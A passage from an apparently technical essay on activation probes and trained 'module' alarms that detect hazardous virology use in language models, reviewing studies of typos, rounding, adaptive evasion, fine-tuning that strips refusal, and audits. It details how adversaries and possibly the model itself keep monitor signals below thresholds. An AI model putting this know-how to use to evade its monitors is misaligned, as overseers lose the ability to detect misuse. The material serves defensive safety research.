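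Probes that covered the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. With an error in every second word, the attention probe still lost only about 4 points, but a neural-network probe that averaged over the message lost 17. The probe at the last token could be repaired with little extra computation. The software adds about 30 fixed tokens after the message, takes the reading at the end of them, and discards them before the model answers. With a probe fitted to that position, detection was 98.7 per cent despite the errors.

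Unfamiliar datasets were a bigger problem than typing errors. David and colleagues also fitted their probes with each dataset left out in turn, then tested them on the missing one. Even with no typing errors added, the ranking score fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. On the seven datasets that contained both harmful and harmless messages, the linear probe detected only 39 per cent of the harmful ones at 1 per cent false alarms. The repair raised this to 47 per cent. The original figure of 97.4 per cent applied to new messages from familiar sources, but a service with real users can expect messages from unfamiliar sources.

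A typing error also changes the vector that a module receives, so the module's activity may be unstable at that token. But if the model still answers the virology question, it needs the module somewhere in the run. Module activity measured over the whole conversation should therefore be less affected, but no one seems to have tested this.

### Rounding

Running the same request twice can also give different scores. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can change when a server processes eight requests at once instead of four.

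Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models to recognize positive film reviews and spam messages, then compared their classifications of the same text under different settings. At the end of the prompt, 0.076 per cent of classifications changed, rising to 2.76 per cent by the twentieth token of the model's answer.

Most of these later changes happened because the model had written something different. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. At token 20, 0.15 per cent of verdicts changed where the two runs had the same tokens at the points Khatri checked, compared with 12.9 per cent where the tokens differed. When the runs used 32-bit numbers and only the number of simultaneous requests varied, there were no changes in 201,960 comparisons.

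The changes went in both directions about equally often, so overall accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points at token 20. This is reassuring for most purposes, but a developer who wants to investigate an alarm should save the answer, because rerunning the request may produce a different answer with a different score. Khatri cautions that film reviews and spam are easier to classify than real misuse, and that safety probes with strict thresholds are likely to be more sensitive to rounding.

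### Combining several detectors

A more elaborate approach is to detect several simple elements of behaviour and raise an alarm only for certain combinations. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, defined 23 such elements, including making threats, building trust and discussing payment. Their rule for phishing, in which a scammer tricks people into giving up information, is roughly

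creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking them to provide something OR personal information)

One small neural network, which is not a linear probe, detects all 23 elements from the model's activations. A developer can change the rules without retraining the network.

Requiring two elements to be detected reduces false alarms. If each detector goes off in 5 per cent of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent, both go off in only 0.25 per cent. But the requirement also misses more relevant cases: if each detector catches 95 per cent of them, both go off in only about 90 per cent. Real errors are rarely independent, so the actual reduction in false alarms is likely to be smaller.

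Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on Mistral-7B, an open model, using nine kinds of misuse and harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The rules had an average false-alarm rate of 0.00 to two decimal places, compared with 0.07 for a classifier trained on each kind of misuse as a whole. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations not flagged, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the classifier. However, on 1,000 conversations from two public datasets, the rules wrongly flagged 8.8 per cent of those from UltraChat and 0.8 per cent of those from DialogueSum.

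The difference may come partly from how the team built the main test. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote both the detector's training examples and the test conversations, so the test conversations may resemble the training examples more than real conversations would. The rules also counted an element if it appeared anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated elements in a long and varied exchange can satisfy a rule.

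The same logic could combine a module's activity with a probe's score. An alarm that requires both virology activity and a high score for harmful intent would not sound for most of the vaccine laboratory's work or for most angry messages about other subjects, but it would also stay silent if either signal were low. An alarm that requires only one of them would miss less, but it would bring back the laboratory's false alarms.

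## Inputs chosen to keep the signal low

For a prompt-level adversary, the question is whether some input gets the harmful answer while the signal stays below its threshold. Let S(x, y) be the signal when the model answers input x with y, and let τ be the threshold. The chance of a silent harmful answer to x is

E(x) = Pr(y is harmful and S(x, y) < τ)

A test on ordinary requests estimates the average of E(x), but an adversary looks for the input with the largest E(x). That maximum may be close to 1 even if the average is 0.05.

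The gap between these two numbers depends on how closely the signal follows the answer. If every input that could lead the model to write a given harmful answer produces a signal above τ, nobody can get that answer while the module stays quiet. If the signal varies widely among those inputs, an adversary can search for one that keeps it below τ.

A probe's score is only loosely related to the model's answer, because a low score requires only a certain value along one direction, which training never tied to the skill. An adversary may still fail, because prompts can't produce every possible activation, and there may be no text that gives both a low score and a harmful answer.

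Training is supposed to create the connection between the dangerous skill and the module. If the developer adds up the ablation effect over the whole answer, a silent harmful answer is at most eᶜ times as likely as it would be from the ablated model on the same input. This limit, derived earlier, holds for every input, including one that an adversary has chosen. Suppose the ablated model writes a working protocol once in a million attempts on ordinary requests, but once in a hundred on the best prompt anyone can devise, perhaps because the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. With c at 3, the limit for that prompt is about 20 per cent. For measures that take less compute, such as the size of the module's contribution, there is no useful limit, and only experiments can settle the question.

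An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to make a model or its safeguards fail. Obfuscated activations are internal states that still produce harmful behaviour but look harmless to a monitor. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) cite research from 2024 that produced such states against monitors of internal activations. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do the same to a trained module.

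### What the adversary knows

Suppose one harmful request in 1,000 gets past an alarm by chance. Someone who knows nothing about the alarm will set it off about 999 times for each success. If they can tell when they set it off, for instance because the service blocks the request, they can learn from each failure. But the developer sees the failures too and can close the account. The developer can hide whether a request set off the alarm by not reacting visibly, but then the alarm doesn't stop the answer.

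Someone with the full weights of the model and the alarm can test requests in private, so the developer sees only the request that worked. If each random attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. A search guided by earlier failures would need fewer attempts.

Aremu and colleagues point out that many services run openly released models and that the most widely used detectors are also public, so a user can have an exact copy of the detector. If the model is public but the probe is secret, the user can fit a similar probe. A secret module would be harder to imitate, because the user would have to repeat the pretraining, including on the hazardous text. This advantage would disappear if the weights leaked.

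### Adaptive evaluation

Researchers learned from work on image recognition to assume a well-informed adversary. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier give it the wrong label. Many researchers proposed defences and tested them on existing attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set a stricter standard. It defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works, and restricted only by the threat model, which specifies what the adversary can do. It also suggests running many attacks and counting the best one for each picture. If two attacks each get past an alarm on a different three of ten requests, an adversary who picks the right attack for each request gets past it on six of the ten.

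Few defences survived this kind of test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the defenders had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that such testing cannot be automated. A developer who reports that an alarm passed an adaptive test therefore also needs to show how hard the testers tried to get past it.

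### Detection is about as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the difficulty of detecting a manipulated input is closely connected to the difficulty of classifying it correctly.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

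1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose ε is 8 and an adversary has moved a picture by 4. The search always succeeds, because the original is within 4 of the altered picture and the detector accepts the original. Whatever the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

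The search would take far too long for the classifier to be usable, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. One detector supposedly achieved 75 per cent robust accuracy on small colour pictures at a distance of 2.9. This implied that a slow classifier could achieve 75 per cent at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied such improvements, though none of their papers had claimed one. Another detector's results covered changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest picture of a different digit.

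Slow classifiers may be that much better. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation, but does not claim to have proved it.

The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, a limit on how far the adversary can move the input, and correct handling of the original input without a rejection. For text, the distance could be the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. If an assistant with a backup alarm either refuses or sounds the alarm for every version of a hazardous request within 20 token changes, the construction gives a slow assistant that refuses every version within 10 changes, with no alarm. In this setting, the alarm can at most double the distance over which the assistant is protected, unless slow computation can achieve much more than anyone has shown.

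A plain tripwire on an assistant that answers virology questions doesn't meet the last condition, because it should fire on the original request. But the tripwire is itself a classifier with two labels, hazardous and harmless, so the difficulty of robust classification applies to it directly. A real adversary can also write an entirely new request, which a limit on token changes doesn't cover.

A robust alarm may still be possible, but a developer who claims to have one should be able to explain why it works where robust classifiers have struggled. One explanation would be that the skill is confined entirely to the module, since no rewording could then draw it from the rest of the network.

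### An adaptive test of a probe and a trained signal

Aremu and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to a test of a module alarm. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, so that its activations would point towards a random direction determined by a secret key during harmful answers, and away from it during harmless ones. The alarm measures how closely the activations align with that direction, averaged over the answer.

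Training creates the signal, as it does with a module. But the model can write a harmful answer without the secret direction, whereas it is supposed to need a module to do so.

The researchers compared this alarm with an ordinary probe and two guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. The adversary in the adaptive test knew the method but could not use the actual detector, so it had to work against a stand-in. The stand-in for the probe was a second, independently trained probe, and the stand-in for the secret direction was a detector with a different key. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each alarm missed with its threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms.

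| Alarm | Attack that ignores the alarm | Adaptive version of that attack | Highest share missed in five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (guard model) | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard (guard model) | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Secret direction | 68% | 37% | 68% |

The probe caught only 7 per cent of harmful answers in the adaptive test. Knowing the method helped the adversary because anyone who trains a new probe finds much the same direction again, as Aremu and colleagues explain.

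They also report that the secret direction more than halved the rate of evasion, from 79 per cent for the next-best alarm to 37 per cent. That comparison is too generous, because an adversary can ignore the alarm, and the attack that did so was the most effective against the secret direction, getting past it 68 per cent of the time. The best attacks against the other alarms succeeded 88 to 93 per cent of the time, so the secret direction is still better, but it missed most of the harmful answers under its own best attack.

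Its advantage in the adaptive test depends on the key. For each key, the researchers collected prompts that produced a harmful answer without setting off that key's detector. Between 24 and 59 per cent of the harmful answers to these prompts also got past detectors with other keys. Training had connected the signal to harmful answers, but the researchers still found prompts that avoided it for every key they tried. They didn't test adversaries who could query the real detector or who had its weights.

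A module might do better because the skill depends on it, but this experiment gives us reason not to assume that a signal is hard to avoid just because training put it there. On the attack in the table's second column, the secret direction had a ranking score of 0.90 but missed 68 per cent of harmful answers at the chosen threshold. RouteScan's ranking scores of just over 0.91 could therefore come with a similar miss rate.

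The empirical results of a second adaptive test, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), don't count as evidence. The paper reported that a probe did far better on Llama than on Mistral, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left the empirical results unsupported. Mitra also wrote that the paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. The argument is that an alarm that compares the activations at one layer with a harmless reference will miss any attack whose activations fall inside the reference. This is almost true by definition, and it leaves open whether a user can find a prompt that produces both such activations and a harmful answer.

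### Training the detector on hard cases

One response is to collect the inputs that got past the detector and train it on them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with a detector that protects web agents, which are models that operate a browser, from malicious pop-ups. The attacks compromised two agents in 91.5 and 87.0 per cent of cases before the detector was retrained, and in none afterwards.

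But false alarms on similar pop-ups containing legitimate notices rose from 1.1 per cent to 38.9 per cent for one agent and 76.7 per cent for the other. On harmless pop-ups from a separate benchmark, they rose from zero to more than 40 per cent for both agents. The detector had probably learned to recognize a certain kind of pop-up as well as malicious instructions. By the 2018 standard, a retrained detector is a new defence, so a perfect score against the old attacks doesn't show how well it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

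Including similar but harmless examples in the training data, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini, can limit false alarms. But they write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

Whether retraining a module alarm helps depends on why the alarm missed a prompt. If the module contributed to the answer but the measure didn't detect it, a developer could improve the measure or lower the threshold. If the rest of the network produced the answer without the module, the module's output may contain nothing to detect, and retraining the detector would not help. Running the same prompt with the module ablated would distinguish the two cases.

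### Combining signals

Another reply is to use several alarms, so that an adversary has to get past all of them. Leong (2026) tested this with text classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The test used 49 inputs that one classifier scored as safe after an attack on it. Each additional classifier raised an alarm if its score differed from the first one's by an unusual amount. One caught 37 of the inputs, another caught 46, and the two together caught 48. Adding a third caught no more.

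The two classifiers missed 12 and 3 of the 49 inputs, or 24.5 and 6.1 per cent. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about 1.5 per cent of inputs (0.245 × 0.061). One input, about 2 per cent, was missed by both. That is close to the independent rate, but 49 inputs are too few to tell whether the misses are independent. The 95 per cent uncertainty range for the joint miss rate is about 0.4 to 11 per cent, which also includes the 6.1 per cent we would expect if the other classifier missed every input that the better one missed.

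The extra detections come with more false alarms. Leong set each threshold so that about 5 per cent of clean inputs would exceed it, so an alarm triggered by either classifier would go off on between 5 and 10 per cent of clean inputs.

More importantly, the attacks had targeted only the first classifier. In a separate experiment, the adversary had the weights of two classifiers, and both ended up scoring the input as safe for 11 of 20 prompts. Some of those prompts had a safe score from one classifier from the start. The adversary succeeded with 6 of the 13 prompts that both had first scored as unsafe. The two classifiers were versions of the same model from different stages of training, so a less similar pair might have resisted the attack better. Leong found no clear sign in the first experiment that dissimilar classifiers disagreed more, though with only four models the study could have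 missed an effect.

Leong also found that when 22 inputs that had fooled the first classifier appeared in simulated traffic, a monitor of a second classifier's scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs used the same 22 inputs, so the 14 alarms are not independent and don't give a detection rate.

For a module and a probe, we can calculate how much the overlap would matter. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of hazardous runs, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

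joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the module alarm misses 10 per cent and the probe 20 per cent:

| Relation between the misses | Joint miss rate | Silent runs per 1,000 hazardous runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 2% | 20 |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 8% | 80 |
| Every module miss is also a probe miss | 10% | 100 |

In the last case, the probe adds nothing. Even the first row is only an average over requests that nobody selected to evade the alarms. If an adversary can test 1,000 requests in private and finds the 20 that get past both alarms, they will send those 20 to the service. Independence between the alarms makes this search longer but doesn't rule it out.

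Aremu and colleagues found that only 16 of 1,000 candidates produced a harmful answer and got past four detectors with different keys, close to the 1.9 per cent that independence would predict (0.37⁴). Of those 16, 6 also got past a fifth detector whose key the adversary didn't have. Candidates that got past the first four were therefore not noticeably more likely to get past the fifth, though 16 is a small sample. An additional detector seems most useful when the adversary has no copy to test candidates against.

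A module alarm may work best when paired with an alarm that responds to whatever keeps the module's signal low, such as a classifier that detects large amounts of virology in the prompt. The two alarms would then tend to miss different requests, so both could miss the same request less often than if their misses were independent. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

In the two-stage system of Kramár and colleagues, a request that scores low enough on the probe never reaches the language model that judges uncertain cases, so an adversary only has to get past the probe. Sending a random sample of low-scoring requests to the language model would catch some of the adversary's requests with a modest amount of extra computation.

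## Fine-tuning that rebuilds the skill outside the module

A customer who fine-tunes the assistant, unlike one who only writes prompts, produces weights that nobody has tested. Fine-tuning may change where the virology skill is stored, how much the model depends on the module, or what the alarm's readings mean.

### Where the skill can end up

Fine-tuning on virology can have three outcomes. The module may get better at virology. The rest of the network may learn the subject, so the model no longer needs the module. Or the module may keep supplying the skill while its readings change.

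In the earlier toy model, the rest of the network adds −2 to r, module A adds 4, and the technical token has a probability of 88 per cent. The outcomes might look like this:

| After fine-tuning | Rest of network adds | Module adds (contribution) | Probability of the token | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −2 | 4 | 88% | 2 |
| Module improves | −2 | 5 | 95% | 2.1 |
| Rest learns the skill, module stays active | 2 | 4 | 99.8% | 0.1 |
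| Rest learns the skill, module goes quiet | 2 | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| Later layers amplify the module tenfold | −2 | 0.4 | 88% | 2 |

Suppose one alarm sounds when the contribution exceeds 1, and another when the ablation effect exceeds 1. Both still work if the module improves. If the rest of the network learns the skill, the ablation effect falls almost to 0 even while the module is active, because the model can now use the skill without it. The contribution alarm keeps working until the module also goes quiet, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary fine-tuning to cause that. In the last row, the contribution is too small to trigger its alarm, but the ablation alarm still sounds because the model depends on the module. A developer who used both alarms would miss only the case in the fourth row.

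A linear probe could detect the rebuilt skill in the third and fourth rows if the rest of the network produces the same pattern of activations as the module did, but nothing in the fine-tuning ensures that. Fine-tuning can also shift a probe's scores when the module alarm still works.

Where the new knowledge is stored also depends on which weights the service trains. If it trains a LoRA adapter on the main network and leaves the module's weights alone, everything the model learns from the customer ends up outside the module. Training only the module would keep new virology knowledge there. But what the model learned from an accounting firm's invoices would also be stored in the virology module, and the alarm might sound whenever the firm used that knowledge.

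### What relearning costs

In the most direct test of rebuilding, *Beyond Data Filtering* ablated the biology module of a 254-million-weight Wikipedia model. It then fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of biology and other text, and counted the steps until the model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology.

With the module ablated, the SGTM model needed 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens, to relearn biology. That is about two thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training set. A model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps, and one whose training data also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science needed 350. The researchers also tested Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model so that its activations on the target text move towards a random vector.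 RMU's effect lasted only 50 steps, or 13 million tokens.

The SGTM model was slightly worse at general text, which might have made it a slower learner. To check, the researchers compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched its general performance. SGTM took about as long to learn biology as the model trained without biology articles. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which the researchers see as a sign that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. That is worrying for an alarm on the module, because a small amount of fine-tuning might let the rest of the network use whatever knowledge it still holds.

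The network probably relearned the biology outside the module. Ablation sets all the module's weights to 0. With the usual activation functions, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all 0 outputs 0 and gets a gradient of 0, so it can't learn. Unless the researchers gave the module new starting weights, the rest of the network must have learned the biology, which means it can hold the skill, though with some tradeoff.

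Roland and colleagues used much less text. They fine-tuned their small story models for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic. The compute ratio on those topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the target text. In the 800-million-weight models with real hazardous fields, GRAM again resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt.

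Auxiliary spread, the setting that controls how often hazardous text also trains the main network, had a large effect on how easily fine-tuning restored the skill outside the module. In the story models, the ratio after fine-tuning was 0.78 with the setting at 0 and 0.97 with it at 1. A developer who raises the setting to improve the product also makes the skill easier to restore.

Larger models seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the test used half a million tokens per field for every model, regardless of size. By my measure, the original training mixture had about 2.4 million tokens per field for the smallest model and 250 million for the largest, so the fine-tuning text was roughly a fifth of the original amount for the smallest model and 0.2 per cent for the largest.

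 The larger models therefore faced a much weaker test, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge when they call the trend expected.

The largest gain over filtering comes from a method with no designated module. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed to catch up with an ordinary one. At about a billion weights, their model needed 2.09 million tokens, more than 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. At 113 million weights, it needed only three times as many. General performance barely changed. However, every model eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of what the largest model had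 trained on.

| Method | Tokens to relearn Wikipedia biology (254 million weights) | Tokens to relearn PubMed medicine (about a billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million, on a filtered model |
| SGTM, module ablated | 92 million | Not tested |
| DETER | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Filtered models needed almost a thousand times as many tokens in one test as in the other. The tests covered different subjects and used different models, and Glarou and Jaggi gave the adversary whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. Their target was also easier to reach, because the ordinary model had learned from educational web pages, while fine-tuning on PubMed teaches the style of medical papers as well as medicine. A developer can use the figures to rank methods within a test, but shouldn't use them to estimate how much fine-tuning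 would restore a dangerous skill.

### Fine-tuning with the module on

The SGTM and GRAM tests began with the module removed, and DETER never had one. They measure how much fine-tuning it takes to rebuild a skill, but a tripwire has to work on a model that still has its module. Nobody seems to have measured whether fine-tuning such a model puts the new learning inside the module or outside it.

Fine-tuning may not rebuild the skill outside the module. With the module on, the model already predicts virology text well, so fine-tuning on virology leaves little error to correct and little pressure to build a second copy. Absorption may also draw much of the new learning into the module. A vaccine laboratory that fine-tunes the assistant on its own papers might therefore leave the alarm working as before.

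A model that still has the skill could need much less fine-tuning to use it while the module stays quiet than the 92 million tokens needed to relearn biology. Fine-tuning would only have to change how the module and the rest of the network share the work, or how strongly later layers respond to the module.

### Freezing the layers where refusal could be restored

The closest evidence on relocation concerns refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on up to 100 harmful examples, which removed refusal almost completely. To find a layer where they could restore it, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, doing this at layer 12 had almost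 no effect, but doing it at layer 15 brought back most of the refusals.

This suggested that a developer could protect refusal by freezing the layers up to that point, so that fine-tuning couldn't change them. Lee and colleagues froze Llama's layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 examples, this time assuming the adversary knew which layers were frozen. Llama, which had originally refused 92 to 96 per cent of harmful requests, now refused at most 1 per cent. The other five models, each with its own set of frozen layers, refused at most 4 per cent.

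In Llama, the recovery point had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Some movement was inevitable because the frozen layers were identical in both models, so swapping their activations could have no effect. But the new recovery point was about ten layers above the frozen ones, and the fine-tuning had still worked. When the researchers froze only layers 0 to 5, leaving the original site trainable, the recovery point stayed at layer 15. In other models the recovery point moved less, from layer 15 to layer 17 in one case.

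On all six models, the freeze did reduce the share of answers that a separate safety classifier rated as harmful. For OLMo-2-13B, the share fell from at least 89 per cent to between 23 and 63 per cent. Some answers did not refuse the request but did not help with it either; they repeated it and remarked that it was illegal.

Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama still refused 91 to 96 per cent of harmful requests, compared with at most 5 per cent without the freeze. The protection held at ten examples but had failed by 25. When 5 per cent of a 100-example training set was harmful, the model learned its intended task and still refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests. When 15 per cent was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. Freezing could protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples,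 but not a service from a customer who can choose how many to include.

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair models after fine-tuning. They split the weight change into simple components and removed the two largest, which restored refusal to between 76 and 100 per cent on four models. On Llama, training for eight passes over the data instead of three reduced the repaired model's refusal to about a third of the original rate. An adversary who knew about the repair defeated it completely.

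### How far the comparison goes

Lee and colleagues located refusal after training, whereas a designated module holds knowledge that training put there deliberately. There is better evidence that the skill depends on the module than that refusal depends on the part of the model they identified. A hundred examples can teach a model to stop refusing, but rebuilding a field of knowledge such as virology takes far more text. A developer who runs the fine-tuning service can inspect that text, and millions of tokens of virology in an accounting firm's upload would be a strong warning sign.

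A tripwire offers less protection than a freeze, which prevents fine-tuning from changing the chosen layers. A tripwire only measures a module and leaves every weight free to change. The refusal experiments show that a developer can't predict where later training will act once a place is protected just from knowing that a behaviour can be restored there. They don't show that virology skill would move out of a module, or how much training that would take.

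The evidence on refusal is also limited to one kind of fine-tuning, on at most 100 harmful examples from one source. Only Llama was tested with the full series of frozen regions.

### A probe with the right ranking and the wrong threshold

In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe on each original model to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned version. Its ranking score ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, even though the models had stopped refusing the harmful prompts.

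The original threshold often failed. Its accuracy ranged from 50 to 95 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and was at most 60 per cent in 49 of the 72 cases. Fine-tuning had shifted all the scores in the same direction. Suppose harmful prompts score 8, harmless ones score 3, and the threshold is 6. If every score falls by 4, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but no prompt reaches the threshold.

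The developer can partly repair this by resetting the threshold so that about 5 per cent of a set of harmless prompts exceed it, which requires no harmful prompts. On new prompts for Llama, this raised average accuracy from 60 to 71 per cent, but in some other tests it made the probe worse. A developer therefore needs to recalibrate a probe after fine-tuning, but doing so doesn't guarantee that the probe will be reliable.

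The ranking may have survived fine-tuning because it reflects simple information about the prompts. Models that had never received safety training separated the same prompts almost as well, so most of the signal came from pretraining. A classifier that looked only at the words scored 0.83 to 0.85. The fine-tuning did not target the probe or reward changing such basic information.

A module alarm with a fixed threshold could have the same problem. If fine-tuning halves the module's contribution on every request, the contribution may still be clearly higher for expert virology than for ordinary biology but fall below the threshold.

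### Five checks for a module alarm

Lee and colleagues draw five checks from their failed defences, and each has an equivalent for a module tripwire:

| Check | Result for refusal | Equivalent for a module tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the adversary about the defence | Refusal fell to 0 under both freezing and repair | Let testers who know about the alarm fine-tune the model |
| Report the range in which it works | Freezing held at 5 examples on Llama and failed by 100 | Report the miss rate after increasing amounts of fine-tuning |
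| Test harmless requests | One repair restored 98% refusal but also refused 66% of harmless requests | Count false alarms after fine-tuning |
| Compare with a matched control | Shrinking the weight change worked as well as a more elaborate repair under adaptive attack | Compare the module with an equally large group of ordinary neurons |
| Give the defender something to observe | A warning based on the weights caught 3 of 14 failed repairs | Find a sign that the alarm has stopped working |

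A developer could use the second check to decide how much fine-tuning to allow. For example, if the miss rate were 5 per cent after a million tokens of fine-tuning and 60 per cent after ten million, the service could limit customers to a million. The control matters because fine-tuning may change activity throughout the network. If a random group of neurons detects virology as well as the module does after fine-tuning, the special pretraining does not improve the alarm.

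The last check is the hardest because low readings from the module could mean either that nobody is using virology or that the alarm has failed. Examining the weights may not show which is true. Of the 11 failed repairs that the refusal detector missed, 10 came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to defeat the repair. The developer needs to ask the fine-tuned model questions that should activate the module and see whether they do.

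### A new audit after every change

Once the weights have changed, only new tests can show whether the alarm still works. A sensible audit would have four steps:

1. Ablate the module and have people try hard to get expert virology from the rest of the network.
2. Switch the module on, run a fixed set of expert virology requests, and record both the quality of the answers and the module's activity.
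3. Run the customer's ordinary requests and count the false alarms.
4. Run both sets of requests through any linear probe, then refit it or reset its threshold if necessary.

The first two steps together help to distinguish the possible outcomes of fine-tuning:

| Ablated model's virology | Module activity during expert answers | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still poor | High | The skill still depends on the module | Keep the alarm |
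| Still poor | Low | The module's readings have changed | Choose a new measure or threshold |
| Better | High | The rest of the network has a second copy | Don't rely on the alarm alone |
| Better | Low | The rest of the network does the work | Reject the new weights or use another safeguard |

The number of test requests limits what the developer can conclude. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, the chance of catching all of 300 independent requests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Catching all 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the miss rate on similar requests is below 1 per cent. It is much weaker evidence about requests that a customer has chosen to suit the new weights, so the audit should also include some adaptive testing.

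The developer should compare each new version with the model from the original audit, because small changes can add up. Suppose the rule allows the ablated model's score on a virology test to rise by up to 3 points. A customer who fine-tunes ten times, raising the score by 2 points each time, would pass every comparison with the previous version but finish 20 points above the original.

Auditing every customer's model this thoroughly would be expensive, especially the human testing. A service could run the automated tests on every model and save the human testing for customers who upload biology data, train on large amounts of text or have access to the module. The developer's own updates need the full audit, because instruction fine-tuning changes the model that every customer receives.

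## Training against the signal, and evasion by the model itself

Suppose the developer audits one of its own updates and finds that the assistant answers expert virology questions as well as before, but module activity on those answers has dropped from 8 to 3. With the threshold at 6, every one of those answers is now a silent run. The drop has two quite different possible explanations.

### Selection and choice

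One explanation is selection, meaning that something in training favoured weights that give low readings. This can happen without the model representing the alarm, just as a moth can be the colour of bark without knowing about birds. The other explanation is choice, which here means that the model uses a representation of the alarm to keep the reading low. It doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

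The developer can distinguish the two explanations by keeping the weights fixed and changing what the prompt includes about the alarm. If training selected for low activity, activity should stay near 3 whether the prompt describes the alarm as on, describes it as off or doesn't mention it. If the model is choosing to keep activity low, activity should rise towards 8 when the model has good reason to treat the run as unmonitored.

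This test isn't conclusive, because selection can also produce behaviour that depends on being watched. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost, but only some episodes had oversight, meaning that the reward could depend on which square the agent reached. The agent could see which squares were under oversight. In a baseline without gradient routing, it got −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a ghost without oversight or any diamond. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk to nearby ones otherwise. The reward and the visible indicator fully explain this behaviour, even though it looks like concealment.

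If a prompt describes a monitor that played no part in training and the model then lowers that monitor's reading, that would be better evidence of choice, because a habit from training is a less likely explanation. The remedies also differ. If training selected for evasion, a developer can look for the pressure that did so and remove it, but there may be no such pressure to find if the model chose to evade.

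### When the signal enters the loss

The plainest way to select for silence is to penalize the signal:

total loss = L + λS

Here L is the ordinary task loss, S is the signal and λ is the weight of the penalty. Training can lower S by dropping the skill, by moving it to another part of the network, or by weakening the connection between the skill and the signal. The toy model from earlier shows which of these the penalty favours. The rest of the network adds −2 to r and module A adds 4, so the technical token has a probability of 88 per cent. In this example, S is module A's contribution and λ is 0.1.

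| Outcome | Rest adds | Module adds | Task loss | Penalty | Total |
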